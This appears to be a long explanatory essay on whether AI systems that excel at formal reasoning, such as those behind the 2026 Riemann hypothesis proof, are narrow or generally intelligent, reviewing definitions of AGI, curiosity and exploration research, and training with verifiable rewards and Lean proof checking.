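# Narrow Superhuman AI and General Intelligence: Curiosity, Exploration and Self-Chosen Goals

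## The claim that AI reasons superbly but is not generally intelligent

AI researchers have long distinguished narrow systems from general ones. A narrow system is skilled at only one kind of task, however skilled it is at that task. A generally intelligent system can do well, or learn to do well, at a very wide range of tasks. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are hard to classify this way. Many scientists and commentators still call them narrow, although in 2026 they helped settle some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the Riemann proof runs to 17 million lines of computer-checked code.

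People who make this claim have at least two different complaints. One is about the range of subjects AI can handle. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but likened it to the 1997 win by IBM's computer Deep Blue over the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, a special-purpose feat that carried over to little else. The astrophysicist Adam Frank (2026), in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, argues that mathematics follows formal rules, as chess and Go do, so success there implies little about sciences that study the messy physical world. The columnist Gautam Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, instead limits AI's strength to fields with plentiful data, fast feedback and clear right answers, which include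 weather forecasting even though its subject is physical and very messy.

The other complaint is that AI lacks drive. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) recounts a conversation from the week after the proof. A fellow researcher denied that AI could be creative, arguing that no AI had ever come up with a question to rival the Riemann hypothesis. This complaint is the harder of the two to settle, because training a model on more kinds of task would not obviously answer it.

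### The argument step by step

Spelled out, the complaint about drive has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some AI systems exceed people at formal reasoning, that is, at deriving conclusions by explicit rules, so that a reader or a program can check each step.
2. General intelligence requires curiosity, learning from exploration, and open-ended goals.
3. These AI systems lack curiosity, learning from exploration, and open-ended goals.
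4. So these systems are narrow, however well they reason.

Premise 1 has few opponents left. Frank grants that the mathematical results are "without a doubt an achievement". People still dispute how much of the work humans did. Marcus stresses that Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who announced the Riemann proof, guided Claude for months. The mathematician Christina Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, gives the machines more credit. She writes that they propose a strategy, break the problem into smaller claims and run many attempts in parallel, with some AI agents supervising others. But she too writes that the human frames the question and steers, and VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) also describes human researchers as setting the agenda. The steering bears more on premise 3 than on premise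 1, since whoever steers supplies the goal. It is weak evidence even there, because a system that nobody left to choose its own problem has had no chance to show whether it would.

For premise 2, Ziqin Yuan and Jaymari Chua (2026), in *Situation Perception*, appeal to infants, who begin with little explicit knowledge and gradually discover object permanence, cause and effect, and other minds. Yuan and Chua hold that mastery of patterns is not general intelligence, and they count active learning guided by objectives among the parts that language models still need. The case of infants establishes one route to general intelligence but does not rule out others. The view of the psychologist Alison Gopnik, summarised in UCTV's *Three Ages, Three Ways of Thinking*, partly supports the premise. Gopnik separates exploitation, which is setting a goal, making a plan and carrying it out, from exploration,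 and holds that the two trade off. Excellence at exploitation would then not be a sign of skill at exploration. But Gopnik also denies that any single, all-purpose intelligence exists, and if she is right, it is unclear what curiosity is required for.

Alfonso Amayuelas, Piotr Piękos and colleagues give the strongest statement of premise 3 in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026). Their group includes Jürgen Schmidhuber, who has worked on artificial curiosity for decades. They argue that AI agents built on language models explore "stochastically", by varying their outputs at random, rather than curiously. They also divide research into answering given questions and coming up with good ones, and judge that developers have concentrated on answering.

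Premises 2 and 3, if true, show only that these systems lack general intelligence. Concluding that they are also narrow requires assuming that anything short of general intelligence is narrow, but a model that handles contracts, software and number theory has more than one kind of skill. It is easy to confuse "not general" with "narrow" because the terms are used loosely. George Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the meaning of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) has drifted since the term left the technical literature.

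Critics of the whole argument suspect bad faith, or at least wishful thinking. Häggström took the colleague's remark as a case of moving the goalposts. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains of a "shell game" in which people discount each new feat as soon as AI achieves it and name a further one that would really impress them. The charge is fair against anyone who changes the test after each result, but it has less force against Amayuelas and colleagues, whose standard for curiosity comes from research much older than language models. Enthusiasts also make an inference that needs as much defence as the sceptics' one. Adam Kucharski, in *Solving maths won’t solve intelligence*, describes start-ups whose pitch is that machines able to master mathematical reasoning can master intelligence.

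Premise 3 bundles three factual claims, and they need separate evidence:

| Claim | Sections that test it |
|---|---|
| AI exceeds people at formal reasoning (premise 1) | Why AI excels where answers can be checked |
| General intelligence requires curiosity, exploration and open-ended goals (premise 2) | What "narrow" and "general" mean |
| AI lacks curiosity (premise 3) | What curiosity is, and how it has been built into machines; Whether language models are curious |
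| AI does not learn from exploration (premise 3) | Exploring when the best choice is unknown; Games without instructions; Whether what is learned lasts |
| AI lacks open-ended goals (premise 3) | Whether AI systems have goals of their own; Finding questions as well as answers |

### Deep Blue and AlphaZero

The older use of "narrow" had clear cases, such as Deep Blue, which could only play chess. It examined roughly 200 million positions a second and scored them with a formula that IBM's engineers and chess advisers had tuned. It could not play draughts, and it had no way of receiving a request to do so.

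DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in 2017, used a more general method. It started with the rules of a game and an untrained neural network, a large web of adjustable numbers, and then played millions of games against itself. At each turn, a search procedure tried out possible continuations. The network learned to predict which moves the search would favour and which side would win, and these predictions improved later searches. The same method produced superhuman play at chess, Go and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network was useless at Go and at tasks other than board games.

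A single language model can attempt any task a person can put into words. Marcus replies that the Riemann proof relied on Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument, and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of mathematics written for Lean. Medicine and business have no equivalent. This is a good reason to doubt that the result will repeat in other fields. It is a weaker argument about the model, because Lean and mathlib are tools outside the network, whereas Deep Blue had circuits built for chess.

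AlphaZero also raises a problem for premise 2. It learned to play by trying moves and using the results of its games, with no human games to copy, yet it remained narrow. Language models have broad abilities even though they got most of their knowledge from text that people had already written. So learning from exploration is not sufficient for breadth, and a good deal of breadth seems possible without much exploration. Anyone who defends premise 2 therefore has to mean something more than breadth by "general intelligence".

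### How a language model works

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its network contains billions of numbers, called weights, that determine these probabilities. The model computes p_θ(x_t | x_<t), the probability of the token x_t given all the tokens before it, where θ stands for the weights.

Developers first train the network to predict next or missing words in massive amounts of text (*NeuroAI and Beyond*, 2026). The usual measure of error for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The error is about 4.6 if p was 0.01 and about 0.7 if p was 0.5. The training program adjusts the weights slightly to lower the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The network learns whatever helps prediction, including a good deal of mathematics and programming,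 without anyone entering grammar or facts by hand.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which a learner acts, receives a number (the reward) that rates the outcome, and changes so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. For a language model, the actions are the tokens it produces. The reward may reflect human ratings of its answers or come from a program that tests whether code runs or a proof is valid. If a model writes sixteen attempts at a problem and the program accepts four, training adjusts the weights to make the choices in those four more likely and the choices in the other twelve less likely. The attempts differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random, so training already involves a modest sort of exploration.

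Developers normally leave a model's weights unchanged after training. During use, what changes is the text in the context window, which is all the text the model can take into account at one time, including the user's instructions, the conversation so far, documents and the results of earlier actions. A model often does a task much better when its context window contains a few worked examples. Researchers call this in-context learning, and by itself it lasts only as long as the examples stay in the window.

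Amayuelas and colleagues base much of their argument on the model's weights being fixed. An agent that has read a hundred files has more text to work from, but it still uses the same function to turn text into the next token. They call this kind of activity interaction-level exploration and contrast it with model-level adaptation, in which the system's predictions about its environment improve as evidence comes in. They leave open whether computation over the context window could provide some of this adaptation. If it can, fixed weights alone would not establish premise 3.

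An agent, in this setting, is a model that acts in steps: it issues a command, receives the result in its context window, and acts again. Since a model only produces text, other software has to carry out the commands, feed back the results and keep any notes. That software is the harness. (Leon Engländer, Sophia Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, use the word only for the layer that sets up and scores the task, and call the loop that prompts the model the scaffold. Common usage lumps the two together.)

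Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In SWE-Bench Verified, for instance, agents must fix problems that users reported in published software, and the best success rate has climbed from 33.2% to over 80%. Ordinary benchmark scores are a poor guide to curiosity because most benchmarks record only whether the agent completed the task. An agent that repeats a routine from its training can therefore get the same score as one that adapts to what it finds.

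### Ability, disposition and experience

Asking whether an AI system is curious raises three questions: whether it can explore when told to (ability), whether it explores when nobody has told it to (disposition), and whether it feels interest, or anything at all, while it explores (experience).

Researchers already rely on this ability. To collect varied data in most of its test environments, *How To Train Your World Model* (2026) replaced the model's task description at some steps with an instruction to take "interesting exploratory actions". This required no retraining. However, researchers tend to explicitly set aside the question of subjective experience. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026), a study of the questions chatbots ask users, uses "model curiosity" to describe observable behaviour and does not attribute any inner psychological state to the models.

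Premise 3 can be read in three ways. If general intelligence requires only the ability to explore, a system that explores well on instruction meets the requirement. If it requires a disposition to explore, researchers have to observe what systems do without prompting. If it requires felt interest, behaviour alone could not settle whether a system qualifies, and a defender of the argument would also have to explain why a system that did everything a curious person does, but felt nothing, would be less able to learn new tasks.

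An experiment by Engländer and colleagues shows that a model can have an ability without being disposed to use it. They planted the complete answer to each task in existing benchmarks, where an agent would come across it. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday digital chores such as managing emails and calendars, they added a command to the system's help page, with a note that the command "returns the complete solution to this task". An open model from OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b, brought up that note in 97.54% of its runs but used the command in 0.53%. The gap was narrower on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, where the three models in the study came across the planted file in 79% to 81% of runs and opened or ran it in 37% to 50%.

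The researchers checked whether the agents were unable to use the answer or suspected a trap. When the solution was put in the user's prompt or the agent's first step of reasoning, the agents worked it into their plans and solved the tasks at substantially higher rates, so they were able to use it. To check for suspicion, the researchers had another language model classify the agents' written reasoning in runs where the agent had come across the answer and not used it. It found no case of an agent rejecting the answer as untrustworthy, and the agents typically never mentioned the answer in their reasoning. This second check is less conclusive than the first, because written reasoning may leave out some of what drives a model's behaviour. The models also date from 2025, so their exact rates are a poor guide to the strongest systems of late 2026. But one clear case is enough to establish that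 a system can have an ability and fail to use it unprompted.

Instructions narrowed the gap but did not close it. On Terminal-Bench, agents used the planted answers most often when the prompt required them to investigate every file they discovered before continuing. Even if the agents had opened the file with the answers every time, that would not show that they experienced interest in it.

It is less clear whether developers can train the missing disposition into a model. Engländer and colleagues tried three forms of additional training, one of which removed files in the middle of a task and later put them back, but none made agents more likely to use what they had found. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) reports more success with reinforcement learning designed to make an agent adapt over repeated attempts. The trained model explored more, varied its behavior more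 and solved more tasks.

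## What "narrow" and "general" mean

Premise 2 is that general intelligence requires curiosity, learning from exploration and open-ended goals. This could be a claim about meaning, that a system without these traits would not count as generally intelligent, whatever it could do. It could also be a claim about causes, that a system needs these traits to become generally intelligent, much as a runner needs training to finish a marathon even though the rules don't require it. Published definitions can settle the first claim, but the second needs experiments, and a definition helps only by specifying what they should measure.

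The earliest definitions of AGI already differ. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that rival the human brain and can replace human intelligence in almost any operation. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined the term again in 2001 as a title for a book by Ben Goertzel. When the book came out in 2007, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin gave a more demanding definition than Gubrud's, requiring "self-understanding and autonomous self-control" and the ability to learn to solve problems unknown to the system when it was built. They did not mention curiosity, but "autonomous self-control" is closer to self-chosen goals than most later definitions are. An agent that plans and corrects its own work on a task set by a user arguably has some of this self-control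 already.

### Reward in every possible environment

Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected dozens of definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and boiled them down to one. Intelligence, they wrote, measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ_{μ ∈ E} 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

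Here π is the agent, which Legg and Hutter treat simply as a rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, such as a game or a maze, responds to each action with an observation and a reward. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight 2^(−K), so simple environments count most. The weighted total, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

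Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3. A specialist scores a perfect 1 in the most complex environment and 0 in the other two, while a mediocre generalist scores 0.5 in all three.

| Environment | K | Weight 2^(−K) | Specialist's contribution | Generalist's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| C | 3 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
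| Total Υ | | | 0.125 | 0.4375 |

The generalist wins easily, but only because the specialist's environment is complex. A specialist in environment A alone would score 0.5 and beat the generalist. The real sum runs over infinitely many environments, and one that takes 50 bits to describe already has a weight below one quadrillionth. Chess takes far more than 50 bits, so Legg and Hutter give Deep Blue a very low score. They rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward, picks the best-looking action nine times in ten and acts at random otherwise. For the same reason, skill at research mathematics would add almost nothing to a language model's Υ. Its handling of simple, unfamiliar situations would matter far more.

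The crude learner's random actions are exploration in its simplest form. Another of Legg and Hutter's examples shows the value of exploration. One agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn and sticks to it. A second spends 80 turns trying things out, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns the explorer has 36 points and its rival about 90, but the explorer catches up at turn 640 and leads from then on. The formula gives no credit for exploration itself, which raises the score only through later reward. But an agent often can't find out which environment it is in except by acting, so a high Υ does require learning from exploration, and the formula supports that part of premise 2.

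It does not support the rest. A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score. It considers every environment that fits its history, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the greatest expected future reward. AIXI has no separate drive to seek novelty and does not choose its own goals, so neither trait can be part of the concept. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K in general, and real learners with limited resources may well do better with a built-in preference for novelty.

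Legg and Hutter also deliberately kept the reward outside the agent. An agent with complete control over its own rewards could give itself the maximum forever, which would make its score meaningless. Their definition therefore cannot let agents choose their own goals. They consider creativity, consciousness and emotion relevant only if they affect measurable performance, and they expect that creativity does.

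Nobody can compute Υ, for Claude or for a person, so the practical test that Legg and Veness propose in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) has to approximate it. The ranking of agents can also change with the programming language used to measure program length. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the emphasis on many environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, to justify the weights. This objection matters a good deal here because flatter weights would give a brilliant mathematician, human or not, much more credit. Legg and Hutter have not abandoned the approach. They co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which places "Universal AI" at the far end of a continuum of machine intelligence.

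### Efficiency at learning new skills

François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, starts from a worry about skill itself. With enough built-in knowledge or enough training data, developers can "buy" almost any level of skill at a task they know in advance. A high score may then reflect the developers' intelligence rather than the system's. Chollet proposes to measure how efficiently a system acquires skill, given what it started with and how much practice it had:

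Intelligence = average over tasks T of [ ω · θ · Σ_C P_C · GD / (P + E) ]

The average covers a chosen range of tasks, such as those people care about. For each task, θ is the skill level that counts as good enough, and ω is the value placed on reaching it. C is a course of training that gets the system to that level, and P_C is the probability of that course. GD, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution that neither the system's initial state nor the simplest way of doing well in training would supply. P is the share of the solution the system had from the start (its priors). E is the relevant new information it received during training.

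Suppose two learners always reach the same skill on a task where GD is 0.5. Both start with priors of 0.1, but the first needs experience worth 0.4 and the second needs 0.9. The first scores 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 1 and the second scores 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5, so the first is twice as intelligent on this task even though they are equally skilled.

Chollet's definition gives sceptics of AI a better answer than their usual one to Häggström's and Aaronson's complaint about moving goalposts. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it superbly must have used a general ability to learn, which would also serve for other things. That inference fails for a machine that may have acquired its skill another way. On Chollet's definition, no single proof, even of the Riemann hypothesis, demonstrates general intelligence until someone works out what the system already contained. Chollet published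 the definition in 2019, so it was not made up in response to the proof.

It does not follow that the missing ingredient is curiosity. Chollet explicitly declines to model why a system should pursue skill. He mentions curiosity in a footnote about children, who play games and soak up facts of no present use, "a process often driven by curiosity". He remarks that a ten-year-old who had learned only how to get the most sweets would cope badly with new situations. This is a plausible version of premise 2 in its causal form, but Chollet makes the point in passing and gives no data for it.

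Exploration has an odd place in the formula. A course of training can come from a teacher or from the learner's own choices, and Chollet's notation covers both. Since E includes only relevant new information, a learner that wastes a thousand turns on pointless actions pays nothing for them, provided it reaches the required skill in the end. Exploring well raises the score mainly by making that outcome more likely. (Chollet's later benchmark ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions, tests exploration much more directly.)

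Others have found the definition incomplete. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all of it. *A Matter of Time* (2026) objects on biological grounds that an AI system can acquire skill on a fixed benchmark without constructing its own range of tasks or keeping itself in existence, as living things must. It proposes instead dividing the competence a system gains by the data, energy, development and time used to gain it, and giving credit only while the system stays viable. By this measure, a system that learns modestly but maintains and rebuilds its own organisation may be more of a biological agent than a highly capable machine whose tasks somebody else specified. This is about as close as anyone has come to including self-chosen goals in a formula. However, it measures biological intelligence,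 and a sceptic would need some further reason to apply it to a theorem prover.

### Comparison with human adults

Most other definitions compare AI systems with people. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rate a system on two scales. Performance is how well it does a task compared with people, and generality is "the range of tasks" on which it reaches a given standard (quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, 2025). *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises the performance levels: "Competent" means the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th, "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is a "Virtuoso Narrow AI". The general systems of about 2024 reached only the lowest level, "Emerging AGI".

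Under this scheme, a single model can be rated superhuman in one field and only emerging in general ability. Morris and colleagues' general category, as *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces it, includes "metacognitive tasks like learning new skills", which premise 2 also requires. A system could learn those skills from instruction as easily as from exploration. Autonomy has a separate scale, so a system could be rated fully general while taking every goal from its users.

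Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that this framework still treats generality as yes-or-no. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they instead propose five grades of generality, based on how many kinds of task an agent has mastered. That seems right for language models, since neither "narrow" nor "general" describes them well.

The 2026 framework by Burnell and colleagues, including Morris and Legg, replaces the two scales with ten mental faculties, from perception and memory to problem solving and social cognition. Testers would compare a system with a broad sample of adults who have finished secondary school and report where it falls for each faculty. Curiosity is not among the faculties or their many sub-abilities. The closest entries are having one's attention drawn by new stimuli, "goal setting and maintenance", and "knowledge discovery", which covers coming up with new hypotheses and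 experiments. These are all abilities, or things a system can do. Burnell and colleagues call what a system tends to do its "propensities", which they consider important but leave outside the taxonomy. A chatbot that could set sensible goals when a task called for them, but never set any otherwise, might therefore get full marks.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers the most concrete test. It counts a system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results by looking for skills whose scores correlate. The test covers ten broad abilities, each worth ten points, and adds up the points.

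| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Points GPT-5 lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 4 |
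| Speed | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Total | 27 | 57 | 43 |

GPT-5 is now an old model, and its 57% is a poor guide to how its successors would score. But the table shows a limit on how much their most famous achievements could raise the score. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, which this test covers only up to calculus and similar topics, so a model that proved the Riemann hypothesis would gain no points for it. Any rise has to come from the areas where GPT-5 lost points, above all long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning and retain the result, where both models scored zero.

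The ten abilities do not include curiosity or choosing goals. On-the-spot reasoning includes a small test of learning by trial, where the subject must work out an unstated sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, notes that the structure of such tests excludes autonomous agency. The audit also finds that the definition does not settle whether performance on request is enough. The definition therefore does not address the difference between ability and disposition, which much of premise 3 depends on.

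Gary Marcus, who drew the comparison with Deep Blue after the Riemann proof, is one of the co-authors. Earlier, in 2022, Marcus defined general intelligence as flexible and general, with "resourcefulness and reliability" comparable to a person's. Although Marcus is a prominent sceptic, that definition did not require curiosity or independent goals.

Human tests can mislead when given to machines because they rest on assumptions about the person taking them. Legg and Hutter pointed out in 2007 that a computer made up of special routines for IQ questions might get a respectable score and be useless at anything else, unlike any human test-taker. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes a similar point in an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). Mitchell argues that AI is a kind of "alien intelligence", that researchers lack adequate methods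 for measuring machine cognition, and that they should borrow methods from psychologists who study babies and animals. Those psychologists have learned to be careful because they cannot rely on their subjects' own accounts. Mitchell gives the example of Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof but was responding to small, unintended movements by the people asking the questions. A test for machine curiosity could go wrong in the same way, since a model may ask questions only because its training text is full of people asking them.

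Mitchell's criticism makes a score such as 57% less informative than it looks, because a human and a model with that score would probably fail at quite different things. It is not an argument against any particular definition.

### Whether people have general intelligence

All of this assumes that humans are general. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and for years Meta's leading AI researcher, disagrees. At a Paris event recorded in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called human intelligence "actually quite specialized" and the term AGI a misnomer. The Decoder reports that in December 2025 he called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS" and people's sense of their own generality "simply an illusion". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect".

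Hassabis argued that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He conceded that any finite system has to specialise somewhat, but said the brain's design lets it learn, in principle, anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data.

The facts are largely undisputed. Chollet took the same view as LeCun years earlier and gives good examples. People solve small route-planning puzzles almost perfectly when they have to find the shortest path, but when they have to find the longest, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a programmer could write. They pack shapes well in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four. Chollet also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that all problem-solving methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so a method that is better at some problems must be worse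 at others. Legg and Hutter's answer is that the theorem gives every problem the same weight, which isn't necessary. In a world where simple regularities are common, some methods are better overall.

LeCun and Hassabis disagree about which problems should count, and about how much it matters what a brain could learn with unlimited time. "General" is therefore relative to a range of tasks. LeCun has since co-written a paper that proposes replacing the term "AGI" with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*. If LeCun is right that humans are not generally intelligent, premise 2 loses its best evidence, because the usual case for it is that humans are both curious and generally intelligent.

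### Whether it is already here

At the other extreme, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*. They conclude that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent artificial systems exist (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). They assume that humans have general intelligence and set aside doubts like LeCun's as too far from the ordinary debate (the passage appears in the online notes *February 4, 2026*, 2026). They also accuse sceptics of offering hypotheses that "retreat before each new success".

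In response to the complaint about drive, they accept that language models do not form their own goals or act unprompted, but argue that intelligence does not require autonomy. An oracle that spoke only when questioned could still be intelligent. People have both intelligence and autonomy, but this does not prove that one depends on the other.

This is persuasive as a claim about meaning. A person with severe amnesia who can no longer form lasting memories loses ten points at once on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, yet few would say that the person has lost general intelligence. Someone who answered every question brilliantly but was too apathetic to start anything unasked would be a similar case. The oracle example is weaker against the causal reading of premise 2, because somebody had to discover what the oracle knows. If language models got most of their knowledge from the writings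 of curious people, those people's curiosity may have been necessary, even if the models didn't need any of their own.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post written in reply, criticizes Chen and colleagues for switching from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two were the same. The switch matters because "general intelligence" can mean whatever an ordinary person has, even a person with large gaps, while "AGI" has come to mean something closer to full marks on every ability at once. A model could easily have the first without the second, in which case the same facts would support both Chen and colleagues' yes and a score of 57%.

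The leaders of the field mostly use the stricter sense. A few weeks before the *Nature* comment, Hassabis, who defends general intelligence as a concept, told an audience at Davos that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, according to Fortune (2026). Genewein and colleagues list an AI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and another in quantum computing, but still write of human-level AGI as a future development. Legg's forecasts concern "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. Legg deliberately sets this bar well below matching the best human minds, and for years put the chance of reaching it by 2028 at about 50%. Although wondering about things is something people typically do, these forecasts have always been about capability.

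### Which definitions support premise 2

The table lists the three parts of premise 2 separately because the results differ. "Stipulated" means the definition itself includes the requirement. "Empirical" means the definition sets a standard of performance, and we don't yet know whether a system can meet it without the trait.

| Definition | Curiosity | Learning from exploration | Self-chosen goals |
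|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel and Pennachin | Empirical | Learning to solve new problems stipulated, by any route | Partly stipulated, as "autonomous self-control" |
| Legg and Hutter | False for the ideal agent, empirical for real ones | True wherever acting is the only way to find out | False: reward comes from outside |
| Chollet | Empirical | Empirical: a teacher may do instead | Not required |
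| *Levels of AGI* | Empirical | Learning new skills stipulated, by any route | Not required |
| Burnell and colleagues | Empirical | Learning from consequences stipulated | The ability stipulated, the tendency not |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Empirical | Stipulated in small part | Not required |
| Chen and colleagues | False, if current systems lack it | False, if current systems lack it | False |

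None of the definitions in the table includes curiosity. If a defender of premise 2 added it, the argument would be about the meaning of a word, and "AI is not generally intelligent" would no longer predict that AI will fail at anything. The causal reading is the one worth defending, but its defenders must name a standard that systems without curiosity will not reach, such as a full score on Hendrycks and colleagues' measure or high efficiency on Chollet's.

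Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 points in nine of the ten abilities, which is also evidence against the word "narrow" in the argument's conclusion. They do describe current AIs as "narrower than well-educated humans overall", which is fair, but that is a much weaker claim than calling them narrow.

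## Why AI excels where answers can be checked

A program can check code by running tests, a numerical answer by comparing it with a known solution, and a formal proof by going through it line by line. Researchers call a field a verifiable domain if a program can decide whether an answer is right. A model can practise in such a field millions of times without a person grading its work. This is probably the main reason AI is so much stronger in mathematics and programming than in most other subjects.

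### Training against a checker

The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Developers collect a large set of problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem several times, and the checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then compares each reward with the average for that problem and makes the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

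The quantity that training tries to raise is

J(θ) = E_{x ∼ D, y ∼ π_θ(·|x)} [ r(x, y) ]

Here x is a problem drawn from the collection D, y is an attempt that the model with weights θ writes in response, and r(x, y) is the checker's reward. E stands for the average, so J is just the model's success rate. (Many developers also subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.)

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a common version of the method in 2024. The push on each attempt is proportional to its advantage, A = (r − mean) / standard deviation, where r is the attempt's reward and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the rewards of all attempts at the same problem. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and gets two right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right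 attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

The model therefore has to solve a problem occasionally before it can learn to solve it often. If its chance on each attempt is 1%, eight attempts will include at least one success about 8% of the time, and 64 attempts about 47% of the time. If the chance is one in a million, 64 attempts will almost never be enough. Developers get the most from problems the model can solve only some of the time, so they need harder problems as the model improves.

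DeepSeek's R1-Zero, released in January 2025, was trained by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, without any worked solutions written by people. Training raised its single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model also began to write longer chains of reasoning and to go back over its own steps, although neither was directly rewarded. However, the developers chose the problems, and the checker defined success.

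### What Lean adds

A checker that tests only the final number also rewards lucky guesses. The proof checker Lean is much stricter, because a small program called the kernel tests each step of a proof against the rules of logic. A proof with a gap fails, however convincing it looks. DeepMind used Lean as the source of reward for AlphaProof, which, together with a geometry program, reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI and Anthropic have published little about how they trained the models behind the 2026 results, so it is hard to tell how much of the models' skill came from Lean and how much from simpler checkers.

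Lean also allows mathematicians to accept a proof that none of them understands. The day after Levent Alpöge released the Riemann proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves that exact statement, and that the proof is valid. They tested validity with several independent proof checkers, since a bug in one could have let a false proof through. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran a separate check and reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

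The weak point is usually the statement, because Lean cannot check whether a formal sentence means what its author intended. Experts had already vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean's library, so this was not a problem there. It was a bigger worry for the 372 results that OpenAI released in October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that 42% of them came with a complete Lean certificate, but that a few days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

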